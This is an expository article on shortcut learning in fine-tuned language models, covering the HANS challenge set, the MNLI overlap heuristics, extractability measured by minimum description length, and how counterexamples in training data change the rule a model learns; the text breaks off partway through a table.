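# Diverse and adversarial training data as a defence against shortcut learning in fine-tuning

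## How fine-tuned models come to rely on shortcuts

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. The earlier stage, pre-training, uses a large body of general text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned in pre-training to fill in missing words and to predict whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning then uses labelled examples of one task, often several hundred thousand, to adjust the model's weights to make its answers match the labels.

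Fine-tuning does not specify how the model should arrive at a label. If an incidental property of the examples predicts the label well enough, the model can score well by using that property alone. Researchers call such a property, or the rule built on it, a shortcut. The intended feature is the property that determines the label.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which they make by splitting the dataset at random, training on one part and keeping the other for scoring. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, because it will fail on new ones, but it misses shortcuts because the same regularities appear in both parts of a random split.

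*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions.

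At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more pictures with the same layout could not distinguish between these rules. People assume that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. Similar failures occur with real images. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise cows on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did poorly on scans from new ones because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan.

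In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source, where the shortcut may no longer hold. It can be much lower. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language models mostly under a billion parameters, reports that BERT's accuracy falls by more than 20% on language understanding tasks.

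If two rules give different answers on a share *d* of the examples in an in-distribution test set, their accuracies on that set can differ by at most *d*. When *d* is a tenth of a percent, test accuracy cannot in practice be used to distinguish the rules, however differently they behave on other data.

### The tasks and their datasets

Much of the research on language shortcuts uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

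Those sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to about 2,500 online workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. Captions are short and concrete, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Its corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), has about 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 for training.

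Testing a model on new genres does little to expose a shortcut that comes from how people write hypotheses. MNLI's training set covers only five of its ten genres, so half of the test data ("matched") comes from familiar genres and the other half ("mismatched") from new ones. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. But workers wrote the hypotheses for both halves by the same procedure, so whatever habits they had went into both.

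Reading comprehension is another common test bed. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text in the accompanying passage. For example, one passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A program might get this right without understanding the sentence, by finding the one that shares the most words with the question and picking a likely noun from it. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to discourage such matches by asking the question writers to use their own words and disabling copying from the passage. Models still learned this shortcut, according to Du and colleagues, who list word matching between question and passage among the best-known shortcuts in the field.

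### Three rules that usually work

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the most influential study of an NLI shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI used one of three heuristics to judge entailment from the surface form of the two sentences.

A model that relies on the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. It would correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but also wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

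The subsequence heuristic is the rule that a premise entails any unbroken run of words inside it. A model following this rule would wrongly infer "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", where the doctor danced.

The constituent heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not entail it.

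Each rule is a special case of the one before, because every clause is a run of words and every run of words overlaps with the sentence it comes from.

In MNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed by it, so fine-tuning rewards a model for relying on overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full word overlap where entailment was the correct label, and 261 where it was not. The counts were 1,274 and 72 when the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise, and 1,004 and 58 when it was a constituent. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the full-overlap pairs and found nearly the same numbers, 2,139 and 241. Du and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses, who seem often to have produced an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise.

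The 261 unfavourable pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so a model that followed the overlap rule wherever it applied, and judged every other pair perfectly, would still score above 99.9% on test data with the same proportions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these pairs by adding a second shortcut, "negation only in the premise means contradiction", without giving up the overlap rule for other pairs.

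### The HANS challenge set

A challenge set is a collection of examples built so that a model relying on a given shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from thirty sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of its ten templates and the wrong answer on the rest. A typical template of the second kind pairs "The N1 near the N2 V" with "The N2 V".

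Because the sentences in HANS are artificial, McCoy and colleagues had to rule out causes of failure other than shortcuts. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that no model could reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates need. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. An answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

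Four models trained on MNLI all scored between 93% and 100% on the HANS pairs where the correct label was entailment. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical parse of each sentence, and BERT was then a state-of-the-art pre-trained model.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS non-entailment: overlap | HANS non-entailment: subsequence | HANS non-entailment: constituent |
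|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS example, as the breakdown by correct label shows. Its six scores average about 55%, which without that breakdown would look like guessing. Within the overlap cases, it scored 39% on pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on plain swaps of subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

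The difficulty of the HANS sentences alone would not explain why the models' errors were concentrated on one label. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the sentences to people. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97%. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 others who had missed at least one of ten easy control questions. Earlier research had found 92% accuracy for such workers on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the workers' errors were spread almost evenly across the two labels, with 75% correct on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs.

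### The training data or the model

McCoy and colleagues attribute models' reliance on heuristics to both training data and architecture, but mostly to the data. SPINN's somewhat better scores on subsequences and constituents suggest that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model with built-in grammatical structure can use it.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" bases its main argument on BERT. Earlier tests had shown that pre-trained BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. Fine-tuning on MNLI seemed unlikely to have erased that ability, because MNLI is far smaller than BERT's pre-training data. Yet the fine-tuned model failed every HANS example that swapped subject and object. Most likely, BERT could tell who did what to whom, but MNLI contained almost no evidence that entailment depends on this. The argument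 is indirect, since it combines results from two different tests. More direct support came when the paper's four architectures, including BERT, were retrained on MNLI plus HANS-like examples and did far better on HANS.

Later results point to a larger role for pre-training. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained differently, on the same MNLI data. BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall and RoBERTa about 74%, so the fine-tuning data are not the only cause of shortcut reliance. But better pre-training does not help on every dataset. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and mentions of identity groups serve as a shortcut. On this dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst combination of label and group was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

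Ravuru and Srivastava also distinguish shortcuts that exist in the data from those a model uses, which can be identified only by testing the model. They had a language model rewrite MNLI examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the correct label, then measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten cues that predicted a label in MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model depended on one of the statistically strongest cues, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis.

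Models much larger than BERT can also come to rely on shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, on MNLI and then on artificial pairs in which all the entailment pairs, and no others, had full word overlap. Its accuracy on HANS cases with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero. The artificial pairs were deliberately extreme, and ordinary machine-generated pairs did not consistently cause such a drop. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) reports shortcuts after fine-tuning in three instruction-tuned models across four classification benchmarks. On CivilComments, discarding the minor components of the weight changes from fine-tuning cut the accuracy gap between groups by up to five times, which suggests that fine-tuning had introduced much of the gap. The HANS heuristics are still used to test large language models. *Do LLMs Overcome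 Shortcut Learning?* (2024) bases three of its six test sets on them and adds others for negation, position and style.

### The remedy and what it leaves open

If the training data reward the shortcut, the obvious remedy is to add counterexamples, correctly labelled training examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that follows the shortcut then makes errors during training, and each error pushes its weights towards some other rule. This remedy has become a benchmark for other methods. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) present a technique that leaves the model unchanged and averages its answers over edited inputs. They judge it partly by how close it comes to fine-tuning on data balanced with counterexamples.

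Whether adding counterexamples works depends on which rule the model adopts instead, since a narrow set may only teach it to recognise the counterexamples. Giving up the shortcut may also lower in-distribution accuracy, some of which came from a rule that was right on 2,158 of 2,419 overlap pairs. And a dataset like MNLI contains many shortcuts, most of which nobody has written counterexamples for, so it matters how much the added data also reduces reliance on shortcuts it doesn't target.

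## How counterexamples change the rule a model learns

With a dataset like MNLI, it is hard to tell which rule replaces the shortcut because the data contain many uncounted features. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), Jha, Lovering and Pavlick therefore built an artificial task with one shortcut and one intended feature, and controlled how often each appeared. They expected counterexamples to make a model unlearn the shortcut but not to make it learn the intended feature.

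### Two kinds of counterexample

Each input in the task is a sequence of ten numbers, which the model must label 1 or 0. The shortcut is a 2 anywhere in the sequence. The intended feature always determines the label. Jha and colleagues ran the experiment with four intended features: the sequence contains a 1, it begins with a repeated number, its first and last numbers match, or it contains two matching neighbouring numbers.

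The base training set has 200,000 sequences. Half have both the shortcut and the intended feature, with the label 1, and half have neither, with the label 0. Either feature alone predicts every label correctly, so the data do not favour one over the other. Two kinds of counterexample can break the tie:

- A shortcut-only counterexample contains a 2 but lacks the intended feature, so its label is 0.
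- An intended-only counterexample has the intended feature but no 2, so its label is 1.

In NLI, the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" paired with the hypothesis "The actor danced" is a shortcut-only counterexample to the overlap rule. An intended-only counterexample is a pair whose hypothesis is entailed but shares few words with the premise, such as "The judge was paid by the actor" with "Someone gave a magistrate money". Jha and colleagues note that a few sentence templates can generate any number of shortcut-only pairs, whereas intended-only pairs probably need human writers. Most of the applied work they reviewed added only shortcut-only examples.

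They tried ten amounts of each kind of counterexample, from 0 to 100,000, which gave 100 mixtures for each intended feature. With about three runs per mixture, they trained 1,191 models. Each was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with about 13 million parameters and no pre-training. The test set had 10,000 sequences of each of four types: those with both features, neither feature, only the shortcut, and only the intended feature. It shared no vocabulary with the training data, so a model could not succeed by memorising repeated pairs.

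### Extractability

The four intended features are equally reliable, but a model can detect some more easily than others. Jha and colleagues measured this ease of detection, called extractability, by minimum description length (MDL), a quantity from information theory.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit a label for each one, saying whether the feature is present. Without any means of prediction, each yes-or-no label costs one bit. The sender can save bits by training a classifier on the labels already sent and using its predictions to encode the next portion. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. This is about 0.01 bits when *p* is 0.99, one bit when it is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. The sender retrains the classifier after each portion, and the total cost is

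MDL = Σ −log₂ *p*(*yₙ* | *xₙ*)

where *xₙ* is an input, *yₙ* is its label, and the probability comes from the classifier trained on all earlier portions. If a few examples are enough to detect the feature, the classifier soon predicts with confidence and the total stays low. If detection takes many examples, the total is high even when the classifier succeeds in the end.

Encoding 200,000 labels took about 280 bits for "contains a 1", 80,000 for a repeated number at the start, 120,000 for matching first and last numbers, and 250,000 for matching neighbours, which is more than one bit per label. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) also measured more than one bit per label in a follow-up with a similar network, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They attribute this to overfitting by the early classifiers, which had little data and made confident but wrong predictions. In their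 version, matching first and last numbers was the hardest feature. The shortcut took only about 360 bits, close to the figure for "contains a 1".

A counterexample makes the shortcut a less reliable guide to the label but no harder to detect, so a model may keep using it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off with generated data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Their intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, but they made the shortcut easier to detect by amplifying its signal in the input. With enough amplification, neural networks relied more on the shortcut even though it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear models. The researchers also tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted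 the label. It relied too heavily on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

### What each rule gets right

A model's accuracy on the four types of input gives strong clues about the rule it follows. These are the accuracies that five simple rules would produce in the number task:

| Rule | Both features (label 1) | Neither (label 0) | Shortcut-only (label 0) | Intended-only (label 1) |
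|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answer 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answer 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer 1 only if there is a 2 and the intended feature | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer 1 if there is the intended feature | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that uses only the shortcut cannot distinguish inputs with both features from shortcut-only inputs, because both types contain a 2. If it answers 1 for a fraction *q* of sequences with a 2, its accuracy is *q* on inputs with both features and 1 − *q* on shortcut-only inputs, so raising accuracy on one type lowers it equally on the other. The same trade-off applies to inputs with neither feature and intended-only inputs, none of which contain a 2. If accuracy rises on both types in either pair, the model must be using something other than the shortcut.

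### Counterexamples hurt before they help

Models trained on the base set alone followed the first rule in the table. Jha and colleagues then added increasing numbers of intended-only counterexamples, averaging the results over all amounts of shortcut-only counterexamples. Up to about 2,000 intended-only counterexamples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on intended-only inputs and on inputs with both features, but stayed flat or fell on the other two types. The models were moving towards always answering 1 and had not begun to use the intended feature. Above that level, accuracy rose on all four types, which no rule based only on the shortcut could produce.

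Shortcut-only counterexamples had a similar effect, but the results varied more between runs. The model first switched from one shortcut-based rule to another and only later began to use the intended feature.

The early change was only partial. Among sequences without a 2, the 100,000 with neither feature still far outnumber the 2,000 intended-only counterexamples, so a model that always answered 1 would do much worse in training than one that kept the original rule. Jha and colleagues present the rules as an informal reading of the accuracy curves. They also suspect that, with around this many counterexamples, models pick up other cues, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which would help in training but fail on the test set because its vocabulary is different.

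They also ran a regression of each accuracy on the logarithm of the number of counterexamples, controlling for the size of the training set and the balance of its labels. It gave these standardised coefficients:

| Counterexamples added | Accuracy on both features | Accuracy on neither | Accuracy on shortcut-only | Accuracy on intended-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
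| Intended-only | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.14 | 0.46 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except 0.03, the effect of shortcut-only counterexamples on intended-only accuracy. On average, examples that showed the shortcut failing did not help the model recognise the intended feature where the shortcut was absent, which supports the original hypothesis. The two large negative coefficients fit the trade-off in the rule table. Shortcut-only counterexamples reduce accuracy on the other inputs with a 2, and intended-only counterexamples reduce accuracy on the other inputs without one. However, each coefficient describes a single straight line, so it combines the early losses with the later gains.

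The average also hides differences between the intended features. For the three easier features, shortcut-only counterexamples raised intended-only accuracy, but their effect on shortcut-only accuracy was roughly three to five times as large. For matching neighbours, the hardest feature, the counterexamples had no significant effect on intended-only accuracy.

### Dropping the shortcut without adopting the intended feature

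Jha and colleagues also measured how much information each feature carried about the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used only the intended feature would score 1 for that feature and 0 for the shortcut. When the intended feature was "contains a 1", models came close to these scores even with one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 examples with both features. When the intended feature was matching neighbours, models did not reach these scores even with as many shortcut-only examples as examples with both features. The shortcut's score fell to about 0, so the models had stopped using it, but the intended feature's score remained far below 1. Models learned the correct rule only in runs with very many intended-only examples.

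For the two hardest features, adding shortcut-only counterexamples eventually gave perfect accuracy on every type of input except intended-only. Accuracy on intended-only inputs never became high. This matches the fourth rule in the table, which requires both the 2 and the intended feature. That rule makes no errors on a training set without intended-only examples, however many shortcut-only examples the set contains. For matching neighbours, adding shortcut-only examples never improved intended-only accuracy when the training data had 0 or 10 intended-only examples. When about 1% of the data were intended-only, adding shortcut-only examples sometimes made results worse.

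A challenge set made up entirely of shortcut-only inputs cannot reveal this failure, because the last three rules in the table would all score 100% on it. HANS, an NLI challenge set, also includes pairs where overlap goes with entailment, so it would detect a model that always rejected overlapping pairs. But it has no entailments with low overlap, so it would not detect a model that required both overlap and the right sentence structure. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each type of input. Shortcut-only accuracy matters most if the aim is to stop a model from linking gender to profession, while intended-only accuracy matters more if the aim is to make it understand sentences.

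This problem may be less severe in real datasets than in the number task. About a third of MNLI's training pairs are entailments, and only about 2,000 of those have full word overlap, so a model that required full overlap before answering "entailment" would make many errors in training. It could still require partial overlap. The number task doesn't represent this possibility, because a 2 is either present or absent.

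Jha and colleagues used only one size of base set, so they could not tell whether the turning point was a share of the data (1%) or an absolute number (2,000). They also left open whether large pre-trained models would behave like their small LSTM. Pre-training could change the result considerably, because it can make an intended feature easy to extract before fine-tuning begins.

### Relative extractability in pre-trained models

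Lovering and colleagues tested this with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, four language models released in 2018 and 2019. They proposed that a model's choice of rule depends on the share of shortcut-only examples in the fine-tuning data and on relative extractability, which is the MDL of the shortcut divided by the MDL of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

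The models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one of the 20 datasets, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the shortcut and is ungrammatical. In other datasets, the intended feature involved verbs with a missing object, or words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. The shortcuts in these datasets included sentence length, tense and particular words.

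Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then introduced shortcut-only sentences at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each dataset and model, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99 out of 1. They calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher relative extractability always went with a lower rate. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

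When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it without any counterexamples, although both features predicted every label in the training data. When the intended feature was much harder to extract, they needed a high rate of counterexamples. This helps explain why BERT failed on HANS even though earlier tests had recovered who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy. Word overlap was probably easier to extract, and MNLI contained too few counterexamples to outweigh that advantage.

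These language tests had no intended-only sentences, which contain the intended feature without the shortcut, because Lovering and colleagues found them hard to generate. A model that required both features would therefore have passed. Their number experiments did include intended-only inputs. When the intended feature was hard, models learned to label inputs with both features correctly but still failed on intended-only ones. So the recorded rates show how much evidence made the models stop relying on the shortcut alone, and may be too low for them to learn the intended feature in general.

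The correlation also does not prove that extractability causes a model to choose a feature. To show that it does, researchers would have to change a feature's extractability in an otherwise identical model and see whether the required rate changed. Lovering and colleagues suggested training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing before fine-tuning it, but did not try this.

### Reinforcement learning

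Developers of chat models often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and a reward signal scores it. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, applied the same design to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to continue the opening of a film review, using a common reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. A separate sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations when the prompt had the intended feature and negative continuations when it did not.

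The features were small changes to the start of the prompt. In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie" and the shortcut was an initial "A", so prompts with only the shortcut began "A movie review:". In another, the intended feature was a high rating out of ten and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. In the hardest task, the intended feature was an even number of spaces near the start and the shortcut was a dash.

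GPT-2 needed a larger share of shortcut-only prompts in its training data when the intended feature was harder to extract. It earned a high reward on shortcut-only prompts once they made up 1% of the training data in the "film" task (relative extractability 0.65), 5% in the rating task (0.57) and 50% in the space-counting task (0.19). In tasks where the intended feature was easiest to extract, it needed no shortcut-only prompts in training.

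Cruz and colleagues did test intended-only prompts. Training on more shortcut-only prompts also raised reward on intended-only prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response for each type of prompt it had seen, with no general rule to apply to a new type. This resembles what Jha and colleagues found for their hardest features.

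In the space-counting task, reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features when the share of shortcut-only prompts was high. The model probably wrote a negative continuation whatever the prompt, the equivalent of "always answer 0". When half of the prompts were shortcut-only and a quarter had neither feature, that policy was right three quarters of the time. Lovering and colleagues had seen the same kind of error in supervised fine-tuning, but much less of it.

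Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they thought training had not converged. This filter would also remove any model that had learned to write positive continuations regardless of the prompt, so the published results may understate how often models learned that kind of rule. GPT-2-large gave similar results to the smaller version, but both have fewer than a billion parameters.

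Like the base set in the number task, the artificial pairs that pushed the larger Llama-2-7B towards the overlap rule in Zhang and Pavlick's experiment contained no counterexamples of either kind. The result shows what can happen without any counterexamples, but not how many a model of this size would need.

### Counterexamples already present in ordinary data

The controlled experiments start from data in which the shortcut never fails, but ordinary datasets usually contain a few counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked whether these counterexamples explain why pre-trained models do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch. They found 727 pairs in MNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues counted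 261, though they also describe their criterion as full overlap. Either count is less than 0.2% of the training data.

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT-base scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. A BERT-base network without pre-training scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. The team then removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and when the removals reached 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models also scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

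Pre-training therefore helped the models learn from a small number of counterexamples, but it did not by itself teach them to reject the overlap rule. That benefit fits the account that pre-training makes some intended features easier to extract. The 1% turning point in the number task is not a general minimum, since pre-trained models made progress on HANS with a much smaller share of counterexamples.

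Much of this learning happened late in fine-tuning. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Training error on the high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. This slow learning explains why BERT scored 62.5% here but only about 54% in the original HANS study. A developer who stops fine-tuning as soon as in-distribution accuracy levels off may lose some of the counterexamples' benefit.

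The models improved far less on paraphrases. Tu and colleagues trained them on Quora Question Pairs, about 364,000 pairs of questions labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Two questions made up of the same words are usually paraphrases, and only 247 training pairs are exceptions. The PAWS challenge set consists of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" No model scored above 43% on it.

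To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set. On HANS, which is built from a small number of templates, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and was still around 90% after 11,990 examples. PAWS sentences are also longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and grammatically more complex. Tu and colleagues conclude that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard the pattern is to learn. They did not measure extractability, but their result agrees with what Lovering and colleagues found in their grammar tasks.

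Training on other tasks at the same time can make a few counterexamples more effective. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on question pairs together with NLI and other data, its PAWS accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they repeated the joint training without 228 counterexamples from the question pairs, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random question pairs instead. Removing the 727 counterexamples from the NLI data made little more difference than removing random NLI pairs. Most of the gain therefore depended on the 228 counterexamples in the question data, which were less than 0.1% of its pairs.

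Developers can also look for counterexamples without knowing what the shortcut is. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) selected the examples that a model never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Many of these were counterexamples to the dataset's shortcuts. Fine-tuning again on only the selected examples substantially improved out-of-distribution accuracy on MNLI, the question pairs and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

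### The proportion needed for different shortcuts

The required share can be much larger than any of these figures if the test is whether the model does equally well with and without the shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, used this criterion for five shortcuts in reading comprehension. Three concern SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a passage:

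- Answer position: look in the first sentence.
- Word matching: look in the sentence most similar to the question.
- Type matching: choose the only name, date or other item of the type the question asks for.

The other two shortcuts concern RACE, a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question. The first is to choose an option because it contains "and", a word that often appears in correct answers. The second is to choose the option that shares the most words with the passage and question.

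Shinoda and colleagues trained models on questions that every shortcut for the dataset would solve, then tested them on questions that only one shortcut would solve. Models relied most on answer position in SQuAD and on the cue word in RACE. Early in training on RACE, they relied more on word overlap, perhaps because BERT and RoBERTa can compare words from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn which word is a cue.

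They then fine-tuned BERT-base on 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE, varying the share of counterexamples from 0 to 100%. With 70% counterexamples for answer position, 80% for the cue word and 90% for word overlap, accuracy was the same whether the shortcut worked or failed. Higher shares reduced accuracy on questions where the shortcut worked. For example, if no training answer is ever in the first sentence, a model can learn to avoid that sentence, which is itself a shortcut.

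The 80% and 90% shares are only moderately above the share of counterexamples in an unbiased dataset. In a four-option test, a cue unrelated to the answer would point to the right option about a quarter of the time, so about 75% of questions would be counterexamples. In the grammar experiments, by contrast, the model needed only enough shortcut-only sentences to learn that the shortcut could fail, because the intended feature explained every label.

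Shinoda and colleagues found that the shortcuts models learned most readily needed the smallest share of counterexamples, whereas according to Lovering and colleagues, a shortcut that is easier to extract should need more. In RACE, the cue word had an MDL of about 520 bits and needed 80% counterexamples, while word overlap had an MDL of about 4,160 bits and needed 90%. In SQuAD, at almost every share they tried, accuracy remained higher on questions where word matching or type matching worked than on questions where it didn't.

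The two studies define success differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Lovering and colleagues looked for near-perfect accuracy, whereas Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal accuracy on two groups of questions that may not be equally difficult. If a passage mentions only one person, "Who signed the treaty?" is easier even for a reader who understands the passage fully. A model could therefore do better on such questions without relying on type matching. This problem is less likely with answer position, since a fact is not obviously easier to understand in the first sentence than in the fourth. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the proportion of counterexamples is not enough for word and type matching, and suggest combining it with changes to the training method.

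## Adding challenge examples built from templates

Templates are the easiest way to produce counterexamples, but a model may learn to recognise the sentence patterns. It will then score well on new examples from the same templates without having learned the intended feature. Most experiments that tested for this problem date from 2018 to 2020 and used BERT or smaller models.

### Retraining on HANS-like examples

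After all four of their models failed HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained each one on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set. The additions came from the same thirty templates as HANS, an average of 1,000 per template, but included none of the actual HANS examples. These were the HANS accuracies after retraining:

| Model | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
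|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 94% | 98% | 96% | 26% | 74% | 100% |
| ESIM | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPINN | 92% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BERT and ESIM could therefore learn the distinctions in HANS, which MNLI alone had not taught them.

Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". Yet it scored 100% on the non-entailment constituent pairs. All the constituent templates depend on particular words, such as "unless" versus "because", or "probably" versus "certainly". A model can learn which words go with which label without learning any grammar, so a perfect score on familiar templates is weak evidence that it has learned the underlying rule.

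### Withheld templates

McCoy and colleagues checked whether the models had simply memorised the templates. In each of five runs, they withheld one entailment and one non-entailment template for each heuristic, trained on MNLI plus the other 24 templates, and tested on the six withheld templates.

BERT averaged 56% on the fifteen withheld non-entailment templates, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. On the fifteen entailment templates, its average fell from 98% to 73%. The added examples therefore helped with constructions they did not contain, though much less than with those they did contain, and they also made BERT reject some valid inferences it had previously accepted.

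For seven constructions, the same run withheld both the entailment and the non-entailment template. The two scores together show whether BERT could tell valid from invalid inferences:

| Withheld construction | Non-entailment: MNLI only | Non-entailment: with additions | Entailment: MNLI only | Entailment: with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
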